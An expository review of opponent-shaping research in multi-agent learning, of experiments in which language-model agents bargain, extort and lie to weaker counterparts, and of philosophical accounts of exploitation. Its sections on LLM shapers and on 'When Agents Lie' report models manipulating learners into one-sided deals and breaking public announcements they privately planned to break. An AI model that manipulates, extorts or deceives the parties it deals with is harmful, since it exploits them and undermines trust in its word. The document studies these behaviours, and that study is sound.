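The researchers report that steering also worked in two other tasks, one on holding back a response and one on trust between players. For the trust task, they also trained a version to aim for a fair outcome, so the technique doesn't have to work against the target's interests. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) adapts this kind of test to language models.

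How the steering changes people's learning is less clear. One abstract of *Attractor Inversion* reports that, in the task with two squares, steering significantly changes only how people respond to unrewarded choices. Another claims that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of their decisions.

### Differentiating through the other's learning step

If a strategist knows the target's learning rule exactly, it can calculate how to influence the next step. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2018, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁, as if θ₂ would stay the same. A LOLA agent expects the other agent to take a naive learning step,

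Δθ₂ = α ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where α is the size of the step. It then chooses θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after that step. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, give this formula for an improved version of LOLA. By the chain rule, the direction of improvement is

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + α × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂,

with the derivatives of V₁ taken after the other's step. The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of the agent's change on its own payoff, which is all that a naive learner considers. The second derivative of V₂ measures how the change affects the other agent's incentives and therefore its learning step. The final factor is what that step is worth to the LOLA agent.

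For example, suppose the LOLA agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 against a target that cooperates at random with probability *y*. The LOLA agent always defects after the target defects, and cooperates with probability *r* after the target cooperates. In a long match, the target averages 1 + (4*r* − 1)*y* − *ry*² per round and the LOLA agent averages 1 + (4 − *r*)*y* − *ry*².

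If *r* and *y* are both 0.2, the target earns more by cooperating less. A naive learner in the LOLA agent's place would lower *r*, because it loses points by returning the target's cooperation. For a LOLA agent with α = 0.1, the direct effect of raising *r* is −0.20. But raising *r* also makes cooperation more attractive to the target, which adds 0.1 × 3.6 × 3.73, or about 1.34, so the LOLA agent raises *r*.

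Once the target always cooperates, the LOLA agent can lower *r* again. The target gains nothing by cooperating less as long as *r* is at least 1/2. At 1/2, the LOLA agent averages 4 points and the target averages 1.5. A shaper that starts by rewarding cooperation can therefore end up with most of the benefit.

LOLA agents can still learn to cooperate with each other. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated when each anticipated only a few of the other's learning steps, but both got low payoffs when they anticipated many. When the researchers froze an agent that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the agent extorted the learner. The two LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead had evidently done badly because each was trying to extort the other.

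The imagined learner starts with the real opponent's current strategy, so after one or two steps it still behaves much like the real opponent. After 20 imagined steps it has learned to give in, but the real opponent has not. Payoffs improved when the agents also learned from how their opponents actually played.

LOLA also has to know the other agent's strategy, payoffs and learning rule, and compute second derivatives. It assumes the other agent is naive, which is false whenever that agent uses LOLA too.

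### Treating the learner as an environment

In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues published an alternative called model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which needs no derivatives of the other agent's learning step. The shaper plays a larger game in which each turn is a whole match. Its move is the strategy it will use in the next match, its reward is the payoff from that match, and the state of the game consists of both agents' current strategies. The target learns between matches, and the shaper treats this learning as part of how the environment works. The shaper can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to find, by trial and error, which strategies lead the target to behave as the shaper wants.

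Shaper, a later method by Akbir Khan and colleagues, uses a single network that reads the record of all the matches so far. The network doesn't need access to the target's strategy, because it can infer from the target's moves how the target is learning.

Both methods were designed for one shaper among naive learners, and a shaper that learns by trial and error can easily miss the benefit of shaping. A learner usually plays many matches in parallel and updates its strategy from all of them at once. Suppose there are 16 matches, and a cooperative move in one of them loses the shaper 1 point but improves the learner's next strategy enough to gain the shaper 0.1 points in each of the next 16. The move is worth making because the later gains total 1.6 points. But Meulemans and colleagues show that M-FOS compares the full loss of 1 point with the average later gain of 0.1, so it discourages the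 move. Their own method, COALA-PG, divides the immediate loss by 16 as well, so the later gain outweighs it.

This correction mattered in their experiments, where a learner played 20 matches of ten rounds and updated its strategy after each match. Agents trained with COALA-PG first got naive learners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end. Agents trained with M-FOS defected from the start and earned less. Lu and colleagues had achieved cooperation with M-FOS, but they used simpler strategies and calculated payoffs exactly.

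Shaping also worked in CleanUp-lite, a small grid game where two players collect apples. Apples grow more slowly when a nearby river is dirty, so each player would rather the other did the cleaning. Players can also freeze each other for five steps. COALA-PG agents led naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze them less often. The naive partners still earned more than they did with the other trained shapers, because more apples grew.

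### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues propose that shaping can produce cooperation through extortion. They studied this in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, using memory-one strategies. A shaper that trained against naive learners developed a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, even if it began by always defecting. When two such extortioners then learned against each other, both became cooperative.

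Two extortioners with fixed rules end in mutual defection, so cooperation must come from the learning. If two of the factor-3 extortioners described above start with a round of mutual cooperation, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they eventually reach mutual defection. Before then, each earns on average 13 points more in total than it would have earned from mutual defection.

If one player changes a single probability so that it always cooperates after mutual cooperation, its extra total rises to about 17.4 points, because the other player's extortion rule rewards cooperation. The other player's extra total rises even more, to about 26.3. The other player now has a reason to make the same change, and once both have made it, they never leave mutual cooperation. Each player's attempt to extort gives the other a reason to cooperate more.

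The agents must first become extortioners, which didn't happen in a group made up only of shapers, where all of them kept defecting. Meulemans and colleagues explain that these agents never see anyone learn, so they can't learn from experience that rewarding cooperation changes what others do later. Cooperation became robust when the researchers added naive learners to the group. The shapers moved from defection towards extortion by playing against naive learners, and from extortion towards cooperation by playing against each other.

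Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium in the mixed group, because any player can gain by starting to shape the naive learners. Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, because a player can shape the naive learners faster by departing from it slightly. Agents that started with tit-for-tat departed from it but still cooperated fully with each other.

When three-quarters of their partners were naive, neural networks trained with COALA-PG also extorted the naive learners and cooperated with other shapers, without being told which kind of partner they faced. This cooperation harms the naive learners, because the shapers need a steady supply of them to extort. In these experiments, a fresh learner replaced the old one each time.

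### Agents that adapt within a single match

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that separate naive learners are unnecessary. They used sequence models, which are networks that predict what comes next from everything so far. Such a model can learn "in context", adapting to the history it has just seen without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Within a match, the agent can act as a naive learner by adapting quickly to its partner. Over many matches, training changes its weights more slowly, and the agent can learn to shape partners who adapt.

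The agents were small recurrent networks that played 100-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent played half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, including one for the first round. The agents had to work out from the moves alone which kind of partner they faced.

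Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), first trains a network to predict moves and payoffs, using 200,000 matches between random memory-one players. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice slightly towards the moves that do better in the simulations. The researchers then retrain the network on the resulting matches and repeat the process.

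Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents across ten runs with different random starting points. The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time:

| Partners in training | Agent knows who its partner is | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agents and random memory-one players | No | Cooperation |
| Learning agents and random memory-one players | Yes | Mutual defection |
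| Learning agents only | No | Mutual defection |

In the middle version, the agent received either the exact probabilities of a memory-one partner or a signal that its partner was another learning agent, so it didn't need to infer anything from the partner's moves. When its only partners were learning agents, it had little reason to develop a general ability to adapt. Weis and colleagues conclude that learning to infer a partner's strategy during a match is critical for cooperation.

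They also tested the proposed mechanism in stages. A PPI agent trained only against random memory-one players learned to recognise various fixed strategies during a match and switch to the best response to each. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt within each match, and the new agent exploited this to push it into cooperating on unequal terms. Last, they trained two agents that had learned this extortion against each other. Within a match, each pushed the other towards more cooperation, and further training strengthened this shift until both cooperated.

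The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Over five runs, pairs of A2C extortioners also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

### What the experiments support

The staged tests are the best evidence for the mechanism because they show that confusion between partners can't fully explain the main result. In these tests, the two extortioners moved towards cooperation with no random players present. An agent that can't tell another learning agent from a random player who happens to reciprocate might cooperate with both, and telling it who its partner is would then end the cooperation. This confusion may still help to keep cooperation going, especially with A2C, where cooperation held in the mixed group but sometimes collapsed in the staged test.

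The comparison with agents trained only with other learning agents is also harder to interpret for PPI than for A2C. To remove all contact with memory-one players, the researchers had to replace PPI's initial training data with random moves, so these PPI agents lacked both varied partners and early experience of players who respond to what others do. The A2C agents had no such initial training, and they defected too.

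Cooperation may partly depend on the networks being small. Every match lasted 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues treat as effectively endless for networks of this size. Larger networks might learn to count the rounds, as automata with enough states can, and so learn to defect in round 100, then in round 99 as well, and so on back through the match. Training larger networks on both 100-round matches and matches that end at random would show whether this happens.

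The prisoner's dilemma used here is also a favourable case, because its payoffs fall within the range where a learner that improves in small steps can't get stuck before it fully cooperates with an extortioner. In Mirani and McAvoy's tests outside that range, some learners did get stuck. Meulemans and colleagues used a more complex game, CleanUp-lite, but with separate naive learners. Weis and colleagues also prove that their PPI training has stable points under certain assumptions, but not that the agents will reach a cooperative one.

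They suggest that the same process could work for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI systems, since these already learn in context and train on varied data. But these models differ from the small networks in many ways besides size. For example, most of their training data doesn't consist of repeated matches against partners who adapt.

### When one agent is easier to shape

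Mutual extortion leads to cooperation only if each agent can shape the other. Otherwise, one agent can extort the other, as in the test with the frozen agent. The frozen agent adapted to its partner in every match, but its weights never changed, so it couldn't learn over many matches that it was being extorted.

The stronger agent's gain is less predictable. The PPI extortioner averaged about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point from steady mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner averaged about 1.25, so switching to mutual cooperation would have lowered its score. Weis and colleagues can't tell whether the A2C extortioner found a better strategy or faced an easier target.

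Real agents can be unequal in other ways. One may remember more matches than the other, train more often, or have a developer who stops updating it after release. An agent may also benefit from being hard to shape, as Gilboa and Samet's inflexible automaton does. Both sides could therefore try to commit to their terms first.

But a difference in skill doesn't always lead to extortion. When Meulemans and colleagues trained COALA-PG agents against M-FOS agents, which are worse at shaping, the COALA-PG agents shaped them into cooperating. Researchers could gradually widen the gap between two agents, for example in how often each one trains, to find out how large it can get before mutual shaping stops producing cooperation.

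### Rewarding reciprocation directly

A designer can also skip the extortion stage and reward an agent for reciprocating. One way is to measure how much the other player's last move helped or hurt the agent, and how much the agent's next move will help or hurt the other player. Multiplying the two gives a bonus that is positive when the agent responds to help with help or to harm with harm.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates gets 3 if the other cooperates and 0 if the other defects. These two payoffs average 1.5, so the other's cooperation gives the player 1.5 points more than the average, and its defection 1.5 points less. Suppose both players have just cooperated, and the agent expects the other to do so again. If the designer halves the bonus, the agent gets about 4.1 from cooperating (3 points plus a bonus of 1.1) and about 3.9 from defecting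 (5 points minus 1.1), so it cooperates. After the other player defects, both the payoffs and the bonus favour defection. An agent that looks only one round ahead will therefore play tit-for-tat from the second round on.

This agent doesn't need a model of how its partner learns or naive learners to train against, but it does need a rule for the first round. Without one, it defects because it has nothing to reciprocate, and two such agents then keep defecting.

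The team learners that McAvoy and colleagues simulated are similarly designed with goals that include the other player's payoff. Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues instead try to get cooperation from agents whose only goal is to earn points for themselves.

An agent that reciprocates also shapes naive learners. In the example used for LOLA, the reciprocating agent returns every cooperation, so *r* is 1. The target then gains by cooperating more, whatever its current rate, and both players end up with 3 points a round. A LOLA agent that lowers *r* to 1/2 gets 4 points a round against the same target, which gets 1.5. A designer who cares only about points therefore has a reason to choose the reciprocating agent only if enough of its partners would resist the unequal split.

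## What language-model agents do to weaker counterparts

When two language models bargain or play a repeated game, the stronger one often earns more. It may be modelling the weaker one's limits and choosing its moves to suit them, or it may simply play better against anyone. A high score can't separate these explanations. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a constant defector and a player who works out the opponent's rule both earn 5 points a round from an unconditional cooperator. They differ only against other opponents:

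| Opponent | Constant defector's long-run average | Best response's long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5 | 5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 |

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to keep the game and the roles the same, change only the counterpart, and check whether the stronger model adapts its moves to the new counterpart's limits. It also matters whether the model discovers a limit itself or reads about it in its instructions.

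### Training one language model to shape another

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained one language model, the shaper, to influence how another learns. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model Google released in 2024, so neither started out stronger. They played simple games in 20-round matches. The opponent, a naive learner, saw only the last round and updated its strategy after every match to raise its score in that match. The shaper also saw a running count of all the outcomes so far, and it updated its strategy only after five matches, to raise its total score over all five. The shaper could therefore benefit from changing how the opponent played from one match to the next.

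The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning for both players. They then had each trained pair play 100 matches, with these average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

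In chicken, a player who goes straight while the other swerves gets 3, and the one who swerves gets 1. If neither swerves, both lose 5. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The shaper went straight while its opponent swerved in chicken, and led its opponent to hunt stag with it in the stag hunt.

The payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma were 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the opponent always cooperates and the shaper defects in a fraction *d* of rounds, the shaper averages 3 + *d* and the opponent 3 − 3*d*. An extortion strategy can't push the opponent below 1, the payoff for mutual defection, so *d* is at most two-thirds and an extortioner averages at most 3.67. The shaper's 3.96 corresponds to defecting in about 96% of rounds against an opponent that keeps cooperating.

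An extortioner can't do this because its rule is fixed, and an opponent that learns its best response to a fixed rule gets at least its security level. The shaper changed its behaviour during training. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly to almost nothing. By then the opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, but it kept a habit of cooperating that had worked earlier. The strategist in Deng and colleagues' example exploits a learner in the same way, by switching to a different move once the learner has formed a preference.

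The opponent may have kept cooperating because it rarely tried anything else. Each of its updates used 100 moves, so if it defected once in 1,000 moves, only about one update in ten would include a defection to learn from. With longer training or more experimentation, it might have recovered.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because it saw more. They gave a naive learner a running count too, but reset it every match, and both players still ended up defecting, so extra information within a match was not enough to win. But this learner also tried to maximize only its score in the current match, so the test doesn't show whether the shaper benefited more from its longer record or from its longer-term goal.

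Shapers adapted to their opponents during training. They cooperated for longer with opponents that started out mostly defecting, and still ended up with nearly the maximum payoff. But these scores come from pairs that trained together, and a trained shaper may do little more than defect against an opponent that has already learned to cooperate. Pairing it with a new learner, as researchers have done with small networks that adapt within a match, would show whether it can teach another opponent to cooperate.

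The same method can lead to cooperation if the shaper has a different goal. When the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 6 and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged, the pair cooperated and the opponent averaged 2.86. They tested only this one small model, and each move was a single letter, so it's unknown whether larger models are better at shaping or harder to shape.

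### Bargaining between unequal models

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models bargain with each other: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept noticeably more as proposer than other models did, averaging 83.35 units against GPT-4.1 mini.

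Gemini 2.5 Pro also did consistently better than its partners when it moved first in a game of exchanging resources. A player's score there is the change in its total number of items, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who refuses every trade is sure of zero. A model that ends up with fewer items has therefore made a basic mistake, and its partner needs no special insight to profit from it. (The instructions only told the models to "maximize their total resources", so some may have given up items for the sake of variety.)

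Ríos and colleagues also found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro bargained over a price with a copy of itself, the seller's first offer largely determined the final price, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation was 0.78. A seller that knew this could exploit it by opening with a higher price, but the experiment doesn't show that any model did so for that reason.

A much larger experiment makes it easier to see where a stronger model's gain comes from. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which the buyer knows whether demand is high or low and the seller doesn't. They used three models from each of three companies:

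| Tier | Alibaba | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Qwen3-Max | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
| Middle | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
| Weakest | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |

They paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini in both roles, and each model with a copy of itself. The buyer's average share of the joint profit was:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
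| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

As a seller, GPT-5.2 kept 62.1% against a GPT-5.2 buyer and 64.8% against a GPT-5-mini buyer, so it gained only 2.7 percentage points from facing the weaker model. GPT-5-mini was weak mainly as a seller. It gave up 6.7 points more than GPT-5.2 did when selling to GPT-5-mini, and 14.4 points more when selling to GPT-5.2.

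GPT-5.2 may have noticed that GPT-5-mini, the seller, conceded easily, and pressed it harder as a result. Or it may have bargained as usual and done better because the seller was softer. Researchers could test this by sending GPT-5-mini the same offers that GPT-5.2 had made to an equally capable seller. If GPT-5-mini conceded as much as it had when bargaining with GPT-5.2 directly, GPT-5.2's advantage would not depend on adjusting to the weaker model.

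Weak models also lose money without a stronger counterpart. When models bargained with copies of themselves, at least one side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations in the weakest tier and in none in the strongest, though both sides had instructions to reject such contracts. Many of these losses came from miscalculating revenue or costs, and any competent opponent could profit from such errors without modelling the other agent's limits.

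A model's rank is a poor predictor of which model wins when the models come from different companies. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the joint profit as a seller against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It kept 8.6% against a copy of itself, so it seems to concede easily as a seller, whoever the buyer is. Liang and Xu didn't test models from Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

### A marketplace with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each employee an agent that ran on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

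For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Some of this $5.55 gap may come from differences in the items sold, since Anthropic estimated a gap of only $2.45 for the same items. Even the smaller gap doesn't show that Opus set higher prices for weaker buyers, because it could arise if Opus treated all buyers alike and Haiku haggled less well.

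The employees didn't seem to notice when a weaker model had acted for them. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. A person who can't tell that an agent is getting poor deals has no reason to replace it, so a gap in the quality of deals could last. But this was a small trial among volunteers at one company, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive.

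### Lying in mixed groups

In Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement of what it would do, and then acted. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, and some groups mixed two of these models.

The largest payoff gaps arose in the diner's dilemma, where five players order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. The expensive meal is worth 5 points more to the player who eats it and adds 1.2 points to everyone's share of the bill. Each player therefore does best by ordering it, but each earns 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

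A single Llama playing with four copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.82 points a round, while the others averaged 2.37. With four copies of Claude, it averaged 0.02 and the others averaged 2.62. These are exactly the payoffs that would result if GPT-5.2 and Claude always ordered the expensive meal and Llama ordered the cheap one in 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% of rounds with Claude.

GPT-5.2 and Claude also always ordered the expensive meal when grouped with each other, and earned 2 points each. They made the same choice whoever else was in the group, so the gap doesn't show that they modelled Llama. Llama did worse only in mixed groups. Five Llamas together ordered the cheap meal almost every time and earned 2.99 each, more than five copies of GPT-5.2 did.

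Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats the others' announcements as commitments, and so orders the cheap meal when they say they will. It earned even less when it announced after hearing everyone else. But in all-Llama groups, Llama didn't order what it had announced 98.4% of the time, usually announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one.

Unlike their orders, the models' announcements changed depending on who else was in the group. Five copies of GPT-5.2 kept lying in at least 90% of cases through all ten rounds. With one Claude in the group, both models were truthfully announcing the expensive meal by the fourth round. GPT-5.2 was responding to its counterpart, but it gained nothing because nobody's orders changed. If the stronger models falsely announced the cheap meal more often with Llama in the group than without it, that would be evidence that they deliberately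 exploit Llama's trust.

How often a model lied also varied greatly between games. Claude never broke an announcement in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another, and the other two models had higher maximum rates. In the conditions with the most lying, the model had already written in its private plan that it would break the announcement in more than 90% of the cases where it did so. These written plans may not reflect how the model actually chose, though. Payoff gaps reached only 0.45 points in the public goods game and stayed below 0.40 in three of the other games.

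### Models that ignore their own leverage

A stronger model can exploit a weakness only if it uses its advantages. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found that some models don't use an advantage even when their instructions state it. Four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) each bargained with a copy of itself over a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In earlier experiments with people, the median price was $230,000.

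The researchers then strengthened or weakened each side's position by changing how urgently it needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. With a full description of the house, the median prices were:

| Model | Seller in a strong position | Seller in a weak position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
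| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

Three models settled on the same price in both cases, and o4-mini sellers got more when their position was weak. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but testing four small models isn't enough to show this.

The models in Liang and Xu's experiment did respond to leverage, but less than theory predicts. Their instructions stated how much each side lost by waiting. In theory, buyers should get about 13% of the joint profit when waiting hurts them much more than the seller, and about 91% when it hurts the seller much more. They got 40% and 71%. These models were mostly newer and larger than those in the house sales, but the game was also different, so it's unclear which difference explains the contrast. A model that underuses an advantage it is told about will probably also underuse one it has to discover.

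### Matching the depth of reasoning to the opponent

The most direct tests of the opening question measure whether a model reasons one step further than its opponent, however many steps the opponent takes. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that Qwen 2.5 models don't adjust in this way. Teo tested six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that size largely determined how deeply a model reasoned.

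In one of Teo's games, four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Each token paid in returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player always earns more by keeping it. People usually start by paying in about half their tokens and pay less as they see others holding back. The models' payments stayed flat or rose, even when they were told a round was the last. Teo's paper is a working draft about an older family of models, and it cites a benchmark of 25 models in which cooperation did collapse in the last round.

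In many games, a player's move doesn't show how deeply they reason, because different levels of reasoning lead to the same move, as levels 0 and 3 do in rock-paper-scissors. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore presents four games designed so that each level up to at least 9 leads to a different move.

In one game, two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it. A player also gets a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 for asking for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on. The best reply to a level-3 player, who asks for 64, is 62. Reasoning as deeply as possible is a mistake, since a player who asks for 50 against a level-0 player gets 50, when asking for 68 would have earned 92.

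A model could find these answers by subtracting 2 for each level. To rule this out, another game arranges five players in a ring, with bonuses that make the correct answers rise and fall: 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro against simulated opponents with reasoning levels 0 to 9. When the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models usually adjusted correctly. Their errors came from taking too many or too few reasoning steps, not from choosing the wrong reply at a given step. When they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, by more in some games than others. Models did substantially better when they explicitly reasoned about the opponent's thinking.

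Zhang and Sarkar varied the number of random errors in the past moves. With the fewest errors, a level-1 opponent in the two-player game asks for 68 about 96% of the time, so a model could choose 66 just by counting past moves, with no information about levels. With the most errors, the same opponent asks for 68 about 10% of the time, so mistakes are much less surprising.

Xie and colleagues found a similar difference in hide-and-seek, where GPT-5.4 made much better choices when told what its opponent believed. These models can evidently adjust to a counterpart's limits once they know them, but have more trouble inferring them from behaviour. Better play in general is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the payoff gaps in the bargaining and dinner games, where the models had to judge their counterparts' ability for themselves.

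Newer models may be better at discovering such limits, but the most recent one tested in the bargaining and dinner games is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In addition, the opponents in Zhang and Sarkar's study were simulated players that followed a formula. Researchers could measure how deeply several weaker language models reason, have a stronger model play each of them without telling it which one it is facing, and check whether it adjusts its moves to each opponent's depth of reasoning.

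## When using another's limits is exploitation and when it is reciprocity

A player who alternates between defection and cooperation against tit-for-two-tats averages 4 points a round and leaves the target with 1.5. That is more than the target's security level of 1, but only half of the 3 points each player would get if both always cooperated. Game theorists, evolutionary biologists and people who study cooperation make different comparisons, so they can agree on the scores and still disagree about whether one player exploited the other.

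### Three ways to judge the same match

Game theorists compare a player's payoff with its security level and with what its best response would earn. Here the tit-for-two-tats player earns 1.5 points a round, 0.5 more than its security level. If the opponent keeps alternating between cooperation and defection whatever happens, the player could earn 3 by always defecting. The opponent therefore exploits it in the payoff sense, though this doesn't settle whether the result is fair.

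Standard game theory doesn't provide a way to compare the two players' gains. A player's payoffs represent only that player's own preferences, so a theorist can double all of them without changing what the player will do. Doubling the target's payoffs turns an extortion factor of 3 into a factor of 1.5, although both players behave as before. Calling a 3-to-1 split unequal therefore assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. That assumption is reasonable for two students playing for euro cents, but much less so for a tree and an ant.

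Evolutionary biologists compare each party's fitness, roughly its number of surviving offspring, with what it would be without the interaction. The interaction is a mutualism if both parties gain and parasitism if one gains and the other loses. Biologists also ask whether the behaviour persists under selection, which depends on how its users do compared with others in their own population. A partner's loss matters here only if it eventually affects the users' fitness.

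Suppose points stand for offspring, and a few players who alternate between defecting and cooperating, all starting with a defection, enter a population of tit-for-two-tats players. The alternators earn 4 points against tit-for-two-tats players, who earn 3 from each other. Alternators earn 2 from each other, while a tit-for-two-tats player earns 1.5 against them. Alternation therefore spreads from any starting share and takes over, even though everyone ends up with 2 points instead of 3.

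Evidence of this kind is hard to get in nature. Jones, Afkhami and Akçay (2015), in *Cheaters must prosper*, defined cheating in a mutualism by relative fitness and reviewed several of the best-studied cases. They found many reports of partners that provide poor service, but very little fitness data showing that any of them cheat by this definition.

Cooperative accounts evaluate influence by whether it raises the two parties' joint gain, how they divide that gain, and whether each can influence the other. One precise criterion for the division is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If they would otherwise get 1 each, mutual cooperation gives a product of 2 × 2 = 4. Extortion by a factor of 3 gives 2.73 × 0.91, or about 2.5, and alternation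 against tit-for-two-tats gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Doubling one player's payoffs doubles all three products, so the ranking doesn't depend on the units.

But this solution takes the players' fallback positions as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on exploitation gives the example of a traveller who needs money at once because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. She has only her phone to sell and only one buyer, so she will accept far less than the phone is worth. The bargaining solution treats her desperation as part of the starting point. An agent could therefore worsen a target's fallback position first and then divide the remaining gains in a way that looks fair.

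### Deals that benefit both sides

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in 1996 that a deal can be exploitative even if it benefits both sides, as the captain's purchase of the anchor does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a lost hiker who has to pay $1,000 for water in the desert. She is better off than with no deal, but worse off than with a fair price. Similarly, the extortioner's target gets 0.91 points a round more than it would from mutual defection, but 1.09 less than from mutual cooperation.

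Wertheimer's view needs a standard for a fair deal, and an equal division of the gains doesn't work well. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gains almost $1 million by buying the water, while the seller gains only $1,000. An equal-division standard would therefore imply that the hiker is exploiting the seller.

Wertheimer instead proposed the price the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, without undue pressure or unequal information. A similar standard for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would be the terms a target could get if several partners competed to play with it. A partner who demanded a factor of 3 would lose the target to one who demanded 2, and competition would push the terms towards an even split. However, unequal information and pressure aren't always unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that universities charge students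 for knowledge they lack, and that someone who forgets her lunch can't complain if hunger makes her willing to pay more for a sandwich.

The main objection to Wertheimer's view is the nonworseness claim, which *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* discusses in connection with sweatshops. It holds that a consensual deal that benefits both sides can't be morally worse than no deal. If a player does nothing wrong by always defecting, which holds the target to 1 point a round, it is hard to see how an extortion strategy that lets the target earn 1.91 could be wrong. Wertheimer rejected the claim. One possible reply is that a person may be free to stay out of a deal but still have a duty to be fair if they enter one, just as nobody has to hire a cleaner but anyone who does should pay a decent wage.

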